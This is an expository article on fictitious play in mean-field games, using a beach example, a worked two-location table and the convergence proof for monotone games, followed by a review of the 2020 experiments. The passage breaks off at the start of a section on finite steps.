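# Fictitious play in mean-field games: learning equilibria of large populations over finite and infinite horizons

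## Games with very many players, and three ways to treat time

A mean-field game is a model of a very large population of similar decision-makers, each of whom cares about what the crowd does but is too small to change it. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines introduced the framework in control engineering in 2006, and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed it independently in mathematics at about the same time. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the examples of households that take wages and interest rates as given, and of a pedestrian who plans a route assuming the crowd will not react to it. Solving such a game means finding an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no individual would gain by changing their own behaviour.

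Fictitious play is a procedure for finding an equilibrium. It computes the best reply to the average of past population behaviour, adds that reply to the average, and repeats. Whether the average converges to an equilibrium, and how fast, depends a good deal on how the game treats time. Play may stop after a fixed number of steps or go on forever, and the population's distribution may keep changing or stay constant.

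### People on a beach

*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test problems for algorithms that solve mean-field games, includes a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A beach has seven places in a row, numbered 0 to 6, with a bar at place 3. People want to be near the bar and dislike crowds.

A person's state x is the place where they stand. At every time step, the person picks an action a, which is to move one place left (−1), stay (0), or move one place right (+1). The next state is x′ = x + a + e, where e is a random push that equals 0 with probability ζ, and −1 or +1 with probability (1 − ζ)/2 each. This determines the transition probabilities p(x′ | x, a), the probabilities of landing at x′ after taking action a at x. In some games, such as road traffic, the crowd also affects how people move, so the general notation is p(x′ | x, a, μ), where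 μ is the population distribution and μ(x) is the share of people at x.

The reward for one time step is

r(x, a, μ) = −c₁|a| − c₂(x − 3)² − α μ(x),

with positive weights c₁, c₂ and α. The three terms charge for walking, for distance from the bar and for company. A policy π lists, for every place, the probability π(a | x) of each action, and a person looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time.

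*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) recounts a version of the example in which people choose once where to put a towel relative to an ice cream stall. *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) lets people walk along a ring-shaped beach, and uses that version in experiments that later sections discuss.

### Replacing the crowd by a distribution

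Suppose we want to solve the beach game directly for 100 people. A full description of the situation lists where each person stands, so there are 7¹⁰⁰ possible situations, about 3 × 10⁸⁴, each with 3¹⁰⁰ combinations of moves. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more generally that, even if the number of states |S| stays fixed, a table of values for N agents with k actions each needs |S|kᴺ entries. Neural networks reduce the storage, but exploring joint actions can still take more data and computation as N grows.

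Much of this detail is irrelevant to a person who only cares how full a place is. If names do not matter, we only need to count the people at each of the seven places, which leaves about 1.7 billion possible arrangements of 100 people. That number is still large, but it grows polynomially in N. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) gives the corresponding count for interchangeable cooperating agents, which grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the number of agents, although the exponent is the number of states times the number of actions.

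The mean-field approach lets N tend to infinity. The random pushes then average out, so the distribution moves predictably and one person's choice has no effect on it. We can then study a single representative agent who faces a distribution described by seven shares that add up to 1. With this distribution held fixed, the agent has a standard one-person control problem, a Markov decision process, with 7 states and 3 actions.

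The simplification requires all players to have the same rewards and transition probabilities, and to react to each other only through the distribution. Under suitable assumptions, an equilibrium of the limiting game is also an approximate equilibrium for a large finite number of players. The distribution can become unwieldy when there are many states, so *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) studies games that depend on it only through a short summary, such as the density of agents in a few regions.

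### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

We write J(π; μ) for the expected total reward of one player who uses policy π while the population distribution is μ. Two maps describe the game.

The best-response map BR takes a distribution μ to the set of policies π that maximise J(π; μ) with μ held fixed. BR(μ) is a set because several policies may tie.

The population map goes from policies to distributions. M(π) is the distribution that results when everybody uses π.

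A pair (π, μ) is a mean-field equilibrium if π belongs to BR(μ) and μ = M(π), meaning that the policy is optimal against the crowd it produces. Equivalently, π belongs to BR(M(π)), so it is a fixed point of the two maps applied in turn. For finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon, Guo and Laurière use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps to prove that at least one equilibrium exists. They assume only that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the distribution.

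In the towel example, suppose each person chooses a place once, with no walking cost, and set c₂ = 1 and α = 4. If half of the people lie at the bar and a quarter on each side of it, the reward is −4 × ½ = −2 at the bar and −1 − 4 × ¼ = −2 at each neighbouring place. The next places out are empty, but their reward is −4 because of the distance. Nobody can do better by moving, so this is an equilibrium. It is not quite the best arrangement for the group. A planner would put only 5/12 of the people at the bar, raising the average reward from −2 to about −1.96, but those on either side would then gain by moving to the bar.

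Now suppose that everybody starts at the bar, where the reward is −4. The best responses are the two neighbouring places, which are empty and have a reward of −1. If the whole population moves there and splits evenly, the reward falls to −3 at each place and rises to 0 at the empty bar, so everybody returns. Applying the two maps repeatedly can therefore make the population alternate forever between the bar and its neighbours, even in a game with a simple equilibrium.

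Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the most that a single player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else carries on as before:

Expl(π) = max over π′ of J(π′; M(π)) − J(π; M(π)).

The population term is M(π) in both places because one player's deviation does not change the population's distribution. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In the towel game it is 3 when everybody is at the bar, 3 when everybody is at the two sides, and 0 when half the players are at the bar and a quarter are on each side. Since exploitability scales with the rewards, Perrin and colleagues warn that its absolute size means little. It has to be compared with a reference value from the same game, such as its value when the algorithm started.

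### Three ways to treat time

In the towel game people act once. Once they act repeatedly, J and M need a more exact definition, and the choice of definition changes what an algorithm has to find. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2025), in *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria …*, set out three versions, which the table below restates with rewards in place of costs. It uses one abbreviation. If the population has distribution μ and everybody uses policy π for one step, the next distribution is

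Φ(μ, π)(x′) = Σₓ Σₐ μ(x) π(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μ).

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. It keeps the sum of rewards finite over an infinite horizon, and many finite-horizon models omit it.

| | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon, changing population | Infinite horizon, stationary population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Horizon T and initial distribution m₀ | Initial distribution m₀ | Neither |
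| Policy maximises the expected value of | Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, μₜ) for t = 0, …, T − 1 | Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, μₜ) for t = 0, 1, 2, … | Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ, μ) for t = 0, 1, 2, … |
| Population satisfies | μ₀ = m₀ and μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, πₜ) up to the last step | μ₀ = m₀ and μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, πₜ) for every t | μ = Φ(μ, π) |
| Unknown | T policies and T distributions | An infinite sequence of policies and distributions | One policy and one distribution |

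The finite horizon suits a beach that closes in the evening. People arrive in a known distribution m₀, and what they should do depends on how much of the day is left. For a given flow of distributions, backward induction finds a best response by solving the last step first, where there is no future to consider, and then each earlier step in turn. The distributions are calculated forwards from m₀. With 15 time steps, the seven-place beach has 315 action probabilities and 105 population shares, a finite list that a computer can store and update.

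With an infinite horizon, there is no last step from which to work backward. Laurière and colleagues explain that the optimal policy still generally depends on time, even though the rules of the game never change. For example, standing at the bar earns a different reward at step 2, when the crowd is still arriving, than at step 50, and an optimal policy has to account for this. The value of an action at any step depends on values at all later steps, and the distribution at that step depends on the policies at all earlier steps. Solving the problem exactly therefore means solving infinitely many equations at once, which Aydın and colleagues call intractable in practice.

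Looking only for a steady state removes this difficulty. In the stationary version, individuals still move along the beach, but as many people enter each place as leave it, so the shares stay constant. One table of 21 action probabilities and one list of 7 shares describe the whole equilibrium. Economists use this version for economies they can treat as roughly settled. Because μ is part of the solution and the representative player also starts from μ, the equilibrium doesn't show how a crowd that began with a different distribution would get there.

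If (π, μ) is a stationary equilibrium and the initial distribution m₀ is μ, then repeating π and μ forever is also an equilibrium of the infinite-horizon version with a changing population. For any other initial distribution, the equilibrium sequence has to be found separately, and it may oscillate instead of converging. Laurière and colleagues describe a compromise between the two versions called the discounted distribution, which replaces the sequence with the weighted average (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ μₜ. This average still depends partly on m₀ but allows a policy that does not depend on time.

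### Monotone and potential games

Convergence proofs for fictitious play need some structure in the rewards, and most use one of two kinds. Both are easiest to state when the crowd does not affect how players move and the reward is the sum of a private part and a crowd part, r(x, a, μ) = ψ(x, a) + g(x, μ).

A game is monotone if, for any two distributions μ and ν,

Σₓ (g(x, μ) − g(x, ν)) (μ(x) − ν(x)) ≤ 0.

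This is the Lasry-Lions condition, which means that when the population shifts from ν to μ, the places that gain people tend to become less attractive. On the beach, the distance terms cancel and the sum equals −α Σₓ (μ(x) − ν(x))², which is negative whenever the two distributions differ. Guo and Laurière, who state the condition for the joint distribution of states and actions, prove that when the inequality is strict, any two equilibria of a finite-horizon game have the same population flow. Without the condition, there can be several equilibria. Magnino and colleagues study a beach with two bars and change the crowd term to +αμ(x), so that visitors prefer company and the sum is positive. When this preference is strong enough, they find two stationary equilibria, with the population gathered at a different bar in each.

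A game is potential if the crowd part of the reward is the derivative of a single function G of the distribution:

g(x, μ) = ∂G(μ)/∂μ(x).

The beach qualifies, with G(μ) = −c₂ Σₓ (x − 3)² μ(x) − (α/2) Σₓ μ(x)². With such a function, searching for an equilibrium is similar to climbing a hill. In the towel game, G is −2 both when everybody is at the bar and when everybody has split between the two sides, and it reaches its maximum of −1.25 at the equilibrium.

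Many standard examples are both monotone and potential, but neither property implies the other. The two-bar game has a potential, since +αμ(x) is the derivative of (α/2) Σₓ μ(x)², but it is not monotone. A population version of rock-paper-scissors is monotone but has no potential. The reward for rock is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and the rewards for the other two are defined in the same way. The monotonicity sum is zero for any two distributions, so the game satisfies the condition with equality. A potential requires crowd effects to be symmetric, which means roughly that more people at y change the reward at x as much as more people at x change the reward at y, but in this game more scissors raise the reward for rock while more rock lowers the reward for scissors.

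### Brown's fictitious play

The algorithm is much older than mean-field games. The mathematician George W. Brown proposed it at the RAND Corporation as a way of computing solutions of two-player games, in a memorandum that also described versions for digital computers (Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*). Each player keeps a running tally of the opponent's past choices, treats the tally as if it were the opponent's strategy, and picks a best response to it. If xₖ is the average of one player's choices after k rounds and iₖ₊₁ is that player's next choice, the new average is

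xₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) · xₖ + 1/(k + 1) · iₖ₊₁.

Brown conjectured that fictitious play finds the value of any zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The method does not work for all games, as Lloyd Shapley showed by constructing one with three choices per player in which the averages circle the equilibrium and never reach it. Brown had the players update in turn, but almost all later work has them update simultaneously, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. The difference can matter in a coordination game, where two players who start out mismatched and switch at the same moment are mismatched again. Berger gives a short proof that the alternating version converges in two-player potential games without ties between payoffs. Robinson had already noticed that this version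 seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

The first mean-field results for fictitious play also concerned potential games. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, replaced the tally of the opponent's past actions with an average of the population's past behaviour and proved convergence for these games. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) proves convergence without monotonicity for potential games with common noise, meaning random shocks that hit all players at once.

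## The fictitious-play update step by step

To motivate fictitious play, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo describe people who drive to work every day. The drivers forecast the traffic, choose the best route for that forecast, and revise the forecast when the traffic turns out differently. They have all seen the same traffic in the past, so they share one forecast, the average of the traffic on earlier days. In a mean-field game with a finite horizon, each day corresponds to one iteration, and the forecast is a flow, with one population distribution for each time step.

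### One iteration

Let μ̄ be the average flow so far, where μ̄ₜ(x) is the share of players at place x at time t. To keep the formulas short, we leave out discounting and assume the crowd does not affect how players move.

An iteration starts by finding a best response to μ̄ with backward induction. Let Qₜ(x, a) be the highest total reward that a player can expect from time t onwards after taking action a at place x. At the last time step, this is just the immediate reward r(x, a, μ̄ₜ). At each earlier step,

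Qₜ(x, a) = r(x, a, μ̄ₜ) + Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, a) · max over b of Qₜ₊₁(x′, b).

The best response π takes an action with the highest Q at every place and time. If several actions tie, it can take any of them.

Next, we compute how the population moves if everybody uses π. It starts from m₀ and follows μₜ₊₁ = Φ(μₜ, πₜ). The resulting flow μ often differs from the forecast μ̄. For example, if μ̄ has a large crowd at the bar halfway through the day, players stay away at that time, and the bar is nearly empty in μ.

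Finally, we add the new flow to the average. If superscripts count iterations and μᵏ⁺¹ is the flow produced by a best response to μ̄ᵏ, the general rule is

μ̄ᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − λₖ) μ̄ᵏ + λₖ μᵏ⁺¹,

applied separately to every place and time step. Classical fictitious play uses the learning rate λₖ = 1/(k + 1), which gives all flows so far the same weight, so that μ̄ᵏ = (μ¹ + … + μᵏ)/k. Setting λₖ = 1 instead discards the past and brings back the alternation seen in the towel game. With a constant λₖ below 1, we get what Guo and Laurière call the damped fixed-point algorithm.

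Implementations differ in whether they keep the starting flow in the average. If k starts at 1, the starting flow stays in the average as one entry among k. Guo and Laurière start at k = 0, where the new flow has weight 1/(0 + 1) = 1, so the first iteration removes the starting flow from the average.

### Recovering the averaged policy

The average μ̄ describes where people are, but players also need a policy that produces it. Averaging the action probabilities of the past policies at each place generally gives a policy that does not produce μ̄.

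Suppose all players start at location A and move twice, without random pushes. Under policy 1, everyone goes to B on the first move and stays where they are on the second. Under policy 2, everyone stays at A on the first move. On the second move, players at A stay there and any players at B would go to A, but nobody is at B. After both moves, the whole population is at B under policy 1 and at A under policy 2, so the average flow has half the population at each location.

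If we now average the action probabilities, half of the players go to B on the first move. On the second move, the players at A stay, but those at B return to A with probability ½. This leaves three quarters of the population at A and one quarter at B. The error arises because the average gives policy 2's action at B a weight of ½, even though no one using policy 2 was ever there.

The remedy is to weight each past policy by how often it visits the place in question:

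π̄ₜ(a | x) = Σᵢ μⁱₜ(x) πⁱₜ(a | x) / Σᵢ μⁱₜ(x),

where i runs over the past iterations. (For other learning rates, each term is also multiplied by the weight of flow i in the average.) In the example, policy 2 has weight zero at B on the second move, so everybody at B stays and half the population ends up at each location. Guo and Laurière arrive at the same policy by averaging the share of people who are at x and take action a, then dividing by the average share of people at x. If nobody has ever been at x at time t, the choice of action there does not matter.

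Perrin and colleagues prove that π̄ reproduces μ̄. For each past policy,

μⁱₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σₐ p(x′ | x, a) πⁱₜ(a | x) μⁱₜ(x).

Averaging the left-hand side over i gives μ̄ₜ₊₁(x′). On the right, p is the same for every i, so we only need the average of πⁱₜ(a | x) μⁱₜ(x), which equals π̄ₜ(a | x) μ̄ₜ(x) by the definition of π̄. Therefore μ̄ₜ₊₁ = Φ(μ̄ₜ, π̄ₜ), and since all the flows start from m₀, the policy π̄ generates μ̄ at every step. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo use the same idea in continuous space, averaging the product of density and velocity instead of the velocity alone.

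We can also play the average without computing π̄. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (2021) describes the average population as a collection of subpopulations, each using one of the past best responses. Equivalently, each player draws one past policy at random before the game and keeps it until the end. Drawing a new policy at every time step would average the action probabilities without weights and again produce the wrong distribution.

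The proof fails if the crowd affects how people move, because p then differs from one past flow to another. For example, suppose a bridge is easily blocked, so that if a share u of the population sets out to cross it, each of them succeeds with probability 1 − u. Nobody gets across if everybody sets out or if nobody does, so the average of these two flows has nobody on the far side. Under the averaged policy, however, each person sets out with probability ½, and a quarter of the population gets across. Guo and Laurière therefore treat the averaged flow as the main output in general, and regard the recovered policy as useful mainly when the algorithm is already close to equilibrium.

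With tables, we don't need to store the past policies, because we can update the average share for each combination of place, action and time. Neural networks are harder to average. Keeping one network per past best response takes memory that grows linearly with the number of iterations, so *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) trains a single network to approximate the averaged policy instead. The weighted formula also applies to more complicated games. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) uses it for several populations of risk-averse players, with a separate averaged policy for each.

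When π̄ generates μ̄, computing the exploitability of π̄ takes little extra work. The backward pass of the next iteration already gives the most one player could earn against μ̄, which is Σₓ m₀(x) · max over a of Q₀(x, a). Subtracting what π̄ earns against μ̄ gives the exploitability.

### A worked example with two locations

Suppose players choose once between locations A and B. If a share m of them is at A, the reward is 0.4 − m at A and −(1 − m) at B. Both locations become less attractive as they fill up, but A's reward includes a bonus of 0.4. The equilibrium is m = 0.7, where both rewards are −0.3. The best response is A if m is below 0.7 and B if m is above 0.7. Computing it requires no backward pass because there is only one step.

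If everybody starts at A, the reward there is −0.6, while the empty location B offers 0, so the best response is B. If the whole population moves to B, everybody then wants to move back, as in the towel game, and m flips between 1 and 0 forever. Averaging this sequence afterwards does not help, because the average approaches 0.5 instead of 0.7. In fictitious play, players respond to the average, so whenever it is too low, they choose A until it has risen enough.

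Each best response enters the average with weight 1/(k + 1), where A counts as 1 and B as 0. The first ten averages are as follows.

| k | Average share at A | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.600 | 0 | B | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.100 | −0.500 | A | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.267 | −0.333 | A | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.350 | −0.250 | B | 0.075 |
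| 5 | 0.6 | −0.200 | −0.400 | A | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.667 | −0.267 | −0.333 | A | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.714 | −0.314 | −0.286 | B | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.625 | −0.225 | −0.375 | A | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.667 | −0.267 | −0.333 | A | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.7 | −0.300 | −0.300 | Tie | 0 |

The exploitability is computed for the averaged policy, which chooses A with probability m. For example, at k = 4 the policy chooses A with probability 0.75. A player at A would gain 0.1 by switching to B, and a player at B would gain nothing by switching, so the expected gain is 0.075. In general, the exploitability is 2(1 − m)(0.7 − m) when m is below 0.7 and 2m(m − 0.7) when m is above 0.7.

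Exploitability sometimes rises, for example from 0.022 at k = 3 to 0.080 at k = 5, because the average overshoots the equilibrium and then undershoots it. At k = 10 the average is exactly 0.7, the equilibrium value, but the two locations then tie and the algorithm must pick one. The next average is therefore 8/11 ≈ 0.727 or 7/11 ≈ 0.636, with an exploitability of 0.040 or 0.046. These swings shrink as k grows, because each new response moves the average by at most 1/(k + 1), and always towards 0.7 unless there is a tie.

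The example also shows why the algorithm returns the average and not the last best response. Every best response in the table puts the whole population at one location. If everybody adopted the latest one, the exploitability would be 0.6 or 1.4, no matter how many iterations had been run. The equilibrium needs a 70–30 split, which none of these best responses can produce.

In some models, the last best response also approaches the equilibrium. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo study players who choose their velocity in continuous space and have a unique optimal velocity at each point. Their convergence theorem for players with individual noise covers both the flows produced by successive best responses and the average of those flows.

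### The continuous-time form

Subtracting μ̄ᵏ from both sides of the classical rule gives

μ̄ᵏ⁺¹ − μ̄ᵏ = (μᵏ⁺¹ − μ̄ᵏ)/(k + 1).

The average moves towards the latest best response, by a smaller fraction of the gap each time. If we let the steps become infinitely small and replace k by a continuous variable s, we get the differential equation that Perrin and colleagues study:

(d/ds) μ̄ₜ(x) = (1/s) · (βₜ(x) − μ̄ₜ(x)),

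where β is the flow of a best response to the current μ̄. The variable s measures learning time, while t is still the time step inside the game. The factor 1/s is infinite at s = 0, so Perrin and colleagues keep an arbitrary policy in place until s = 1 and start the equation there.

The averaged policy has an equation of its own. If π is the best response that produces β, then

μ̄ₜ(x) · (d/ds) π̄ₜ(a | x) = (1/s) · βₜ(x) · (πₜ(a | x) − π̄ₜ(a | x)).

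The factor βₜ(x) on the right is the same visit weighting as before, so if nobody reaches x at time t under the current best response, the averaged policy there does not change.

In the two-location game, we start from m = 1 at s = 1. While B is the best response, dm/ds = −m/s, so m = 1/s. The share at A falls until it reaches 0.7 at s = 10/7 ≈ 1.43, then stays there because the best response to any deviation moves it back. The discrete algorithm drops from 1 to 0.5 because it gives B a full step's weight and does not recompute the best response until the step ends. Convergence is easier to prove without this overshooting, which is why Perrin and colleagues prove their results for the continuous version and run their experiments with the discrete one.

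### Averaging controls instead of distributions

In everything above, players average where the population has been. Charles Meynard's *Learning controls in mean field games* has them average what individuals have done. In this model, the state is a position in continuous space and the control α is, up to its sign, the velocity that a player chooses at each moment. The update is

ᾱᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − λₖ) ᾱᵏ + λₖ αᵏ,

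where αᵏ is the optimal control against the population that would result if everybody used ᾱᵏ.

Averaging the distributions and averaging the controls can give very different forecasts. Suppose people want to reach the far side of a lake, and the best response was to go round the left side in one iteration and round the right side in another. Averaging the distributions gives a forecast with half of the people on each side. Averaging the controls cancels the sideways velocities, so the forecast has everybody going straight through the water. Averaging controls also requires actions that have a meaningful midpoint, which velocities have but a choice between two discrete options does not.

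Meynard assumes that the costs are convex in position and velocity, so the midpoint of two paths has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. This rules out obstacles such as the lake. Meynard could not remove the assumption of convexity in position in general, and leaves open whether this learning rule needs it.

The rules also differ in what players must observe. To average distributions, as Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo do, players only need to see how many people were at each place at each time. To average controls, they must see each person's path and actions. For each person, they take a weighted average of the latest path and the path they previously expected, then find the distribution of all the averaged paths. Position in this model is the starting point plus accumulated velocity and noise, so the average of two paths with the same start and the same noise is the path produced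 by the average of their velocities.

One reason to observe others' actions is that a player's costs may depend directly on them, as when many traders buying at once push up a price. Meynard also argues that people can often see their neighbours' choices more easily than the distribution of the whole population. This is plausible for a few neighbours, but the rule requires paths from the whole population, matched by their noise. Commuters, for example, meet different random delays every day. If we average each commuter's paths from two days, the independent delays partly cancel, and the forecast crowd is less spread out than the real one. With equal weights, the noise contributes only half the variance it should. Meynard avoids this by treating each path as representative of all players with the same starting point and the same noise, although players cannot observe the noise directly. Averaging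 distributions therefore seems to require less information, if the aim is to explain how a real crowd might learn.

Both rules work with any procedure that takes a population's behaviour and returns an optimal response to it, so neither requires knowing the formula for the rewards. Meynard suggests that recorded trajectories could serve as this procedure when the players' objectives are unknown.

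## Why the average converges over a finite horizon

In the two-location game, we can calculate the average by hand and see it converge to the equilibrium. To prove convergence in a game with many locations and time steps, we need a number that keeps improving during learning. Exploitability does this in monotone games, but in potential games it can rise for a while even as the average approaches an equilibrium, so the proofs use the potential instead.

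### Exploitability in monotone games

Perrin and colleagues prove that under continuous-time fictitious play in a monotone game, the exploitability of the averaged policy is at most a constant divided by the learning time s. They split exploitability into two parts and work out how fast each changes.

Let ρ̄ₜ(x, a) = μ̄ₜ(x) π̄ₜ(a | x) be the share of players who are at x and take action a at time t under the averaged policy. Let ρ*ₜ(x, a) be the same share under the current best response π*, whose flow is β. The most that one player can earn against μ̄ is

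V = Σₜ Σₓ Σₐ ρ*ₜ(x, a) r(x, a, μ̄ₜ),

and the averaged policy earns

W = Σₜ Σₓ Σₐ ρ̄ₜ(x, a) r(x, a, μ̄ₜ).

The exploitability is E = V − W. As s increases, μ̄ changes but the private part of the reward, ψ(x, a), stays the same, so the reward at x changes at the rate ġₜ(x) = (d/ds) g(x, μ̄ₜ) for every action.

V could change because the rewards change or because the best response does. The envelope theorem tells us to ignore the second effect. At a maximum, a small adjustment of the policy makes no first-order difference to the total reward, so V changes at the same rate as if π* were fixed:

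dV/ds = Σₜ Σₓ βₜ(x) ġₜ(x).

The best response can also jump from one policy to another. V then has a kink, but it remains continuous and the formula holds at almost every s, which is enough for the bound.

W changes because the rewards change and because average behaviour moves towards the best response. The shares ρ̄ follow the same equation as μ̄, dρ̄/ds = (ρ* − ρ̄)/s, so

dW/ds = Σₜ Σₓ μ̄ₜ(x) ġₜ(x) + (V − W)/s.

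The last term is E/s. At fixed rewards, moving the average a small fraction of the way to the best response closes the same fraction of the gap in earnings. Subtracting the two rates gives

dE/ds = −E/s + Σₜ Σₓ (βₜ(x) − μ̄ₜ(x)) ġₜ(x).

The first term on the right is what we want, and it remains to show that the sum is not positive. By the fictitious-play equation, βₜ − μ̄ₜ equals s · dμ̄ₜ/ds, so the sum is

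s · Σₜ Σₓ (dμ̄ₜ(x)/ds) ġₜ(x).

Each product multiplies the change in the number of people at x by the change in the reward there. To find the sign, we apply the monotonicity condition to the average distribution at learning times s and s + h:

Σₓ [g(x, μ̄ₜˢ⁺ʰ) − g(x, μ̄ₜˢ)] · [μ̄ₜˢ⁺ʰ(x) − μ̄ₜˢ(x)] ≤ 0.

Dividing by h² and letting h go to zero turns the two brackets into ġₜ(x) and dμ̄ₜ(x)/ds. The sum over x is therefore at most zero at every time step, and

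dE/ds ≤ −E/s.

The derivative of s · E, which is E + s · dE/ds, is therefore at most zero. The product never increases, so E(s) ≤ E(1)/s. Perrin and colleagues describe exploitability as a strong Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive away from equilibrium and must fall at a known rate. Christopher Harris had proved the same rate for two-player zero-sum games in 1998, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts.

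In the two-location game with everyone starting at A, E(1) is 0.6 and the remaining sum is −2/s³, so exploitability falls faster than the theorem guarantees. At s = 1.2, the bound is 0.5 and the true value is 0.22. In the population version of rock-paper-scissors, the monotonicity condition holds with equality, so the remaining sum is always zero and E(s) is exactly E(1)/s. Therefore, no faster rate holds for all monotone games.

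### Where the assumptions enter

The proof relies twice on the assumption that the crowd does not affect how people move. The assumption ensures that the averaged policy produces the averaged flow, as in the previous section, and it lets us keep β fixed when differentiating V. If crowds slowed people down, a player following the same policy would end up in different places as μ̄ changed, and dV/ds would contain extra terms whose sign is not determined by the monotonicity of the rewards.

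The separable reward matters because the same ġₜ(x) then multiplies β in one sum and μ̄ in the other, which leaves their difference. Suppose a crowd makes walking more tiring but doesn't affect people who stand still. The reward then changes at a rate that depends on the action, and the remaining sum involves ρ* − ρ̄ instead of β − μ̄. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) handles this case by stating monotonicity for the joint distribution of states and actions. The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and it also works for several interacting populations. The separable form is therefore mostly a convenience, but movement that depends on the crowd remains a real obstacle to the calculation.

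Only the last step requires monotonicity. Without it, exploitability can rise even when the average converges. Suppose people like company and the reward is m at A and 1 − m at B, where m is the share at A. If m starts at 0.6, A is the best response and stays so, and m approaches 1, which is an equilibrium. Exploitability, which equals (1 − m)(2m − 1), rises from 0.08 to 0.125 before it falls to zero, so we can't prove convergence here by showing that exploitability always decreases.

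### Common noise

So far, the random pushes have been independent across players and averaged out. Common noise, such as a storm that hits the whole beach, does not average out, so the population's flow is random. Players can still respond to the flow because they all see the storm.

Perrin and colleagues let policies and distributions depend on the history of shocks. With finitely many possible shocks per step, the histories form a tree, and each history Ξ has its own distribution μ̄ₜ(x | Ξ). Fictitious play computes a best response on the whole tree and averages the distributions separately for each history. Players do not need to know the shocks in advance, because a policy specifies what to do after each possible history.

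The proof is nearly the same. Total reward is now an expected value, so every term in V and W is weighted by the probability P(Ξ) of its history. These probabilities do not depend on the players' actions, so they stay constant as s increases. The monotonicity condition applies to each history separately, and a weighted sum of non-positive terms is non-positive. Hence E(s) ≤ E(1)/s again.

In the published NeurIPS reviews, another reviewer called this extension incremental because the terms for different time steps never interact in the proof. That is a fair description of the mathematics but not of the computation, since a shock with two possible outcomes at each of 30 steps produces 2³⁰ histories, or about a billion.

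*Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023) extends the proof to a population that faces one major player, who is large enough to affect everybody. The major player can also gain by deviating, so there are two exploitabilities. In a monotone game, each satisfies dE/ds ≤ −E/s, and so does their sum.

### The 2020 experiments

Perrin and colleagues tested the method in 2020 with the discrete algorithm. They computed best responses either exactly, by backward induction, or by Q-learning, which estimates the values Q from simulated moves without requiring the rules of the game. Their Q-learning explored by taking a random action 20% of the time, and moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. In the Q-learning runs, they also estimated the population's distribution from simulations.

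The first game was linear-quadratic, meaning that players' movements depend linearly on the state and rewards are quadratic. It had 100 positions on a line and a horizon of 30 steps. The reward penalized moving and being far from the population's mean position. The population started in two groups, which merged into a single bell-shaped one, as the exact solution to the continuous version of the game predicts. Exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/k with exact best responses and more slowly with Q-learning.

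The theorem does not cover this game, although the experiment was meant to illustrate the theorem. The dynamics pull each player towards the mean, so the crowd affects how players move. The reward is also not monotone. If its crowd term is −(κ/2)(M(μ) − x)², where M(μ) is the mean position, the monotonicity sum for two distributions μ and ν is κ(M(μ) − M(ν))², which is positive whenever the means differ. Monotonicity requires players to prefer being apart, but players in this game prefer being together. One reviewer also noticed that exploitability never fell below 1 in this game, but this can't be judged a success or a failure without a reference value from the same game.

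The beach game is a better test because it satisfies all the assumptions. It had 100 places in a ring, a horizon of 15 steps and a uniform starting distribution. Moves and rewards were similar to those on the seven-place beach, but the crowding penalty was log μ(x). The population soon formed a peak around the bar. Exploitability again fell like 1/k with exact best responses and more slowly with Q-learning.

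To test common noise, the researchers extended the horizon of the beach game to 30 steps and let the bar close at step 15 with probability ½, giving two possible histories. Before step 15, some people moved away from the bar in case it closed. If it did close, the population spread out evenly, and if it stayed open, they returned. In a harder version, the bar could close at every step up to the halfway point, giving 16 possible histories. In this version, the population spread out more from the beginning. Both ways of computing best responses approached the equilibrium in both versions, and the exact one was faster.

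In the largest experiment, a crowd moved through a maze on a 100 × 100 grid towards the centre. The reviewer who commented on the linear-quadratic game pointed out that exploitability stayed above 1 here too, and that the theorem covers neither of the algorithms used in the experiments. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and exact best responses, but the algorithms take finite steps and Q-learning makes errors. A later section discusses the effect of these errors.

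### Why finite steps are harder

Because the discrete algorithm overshoots, the product of k and exploitability, which corresponds to s · E, can increase.

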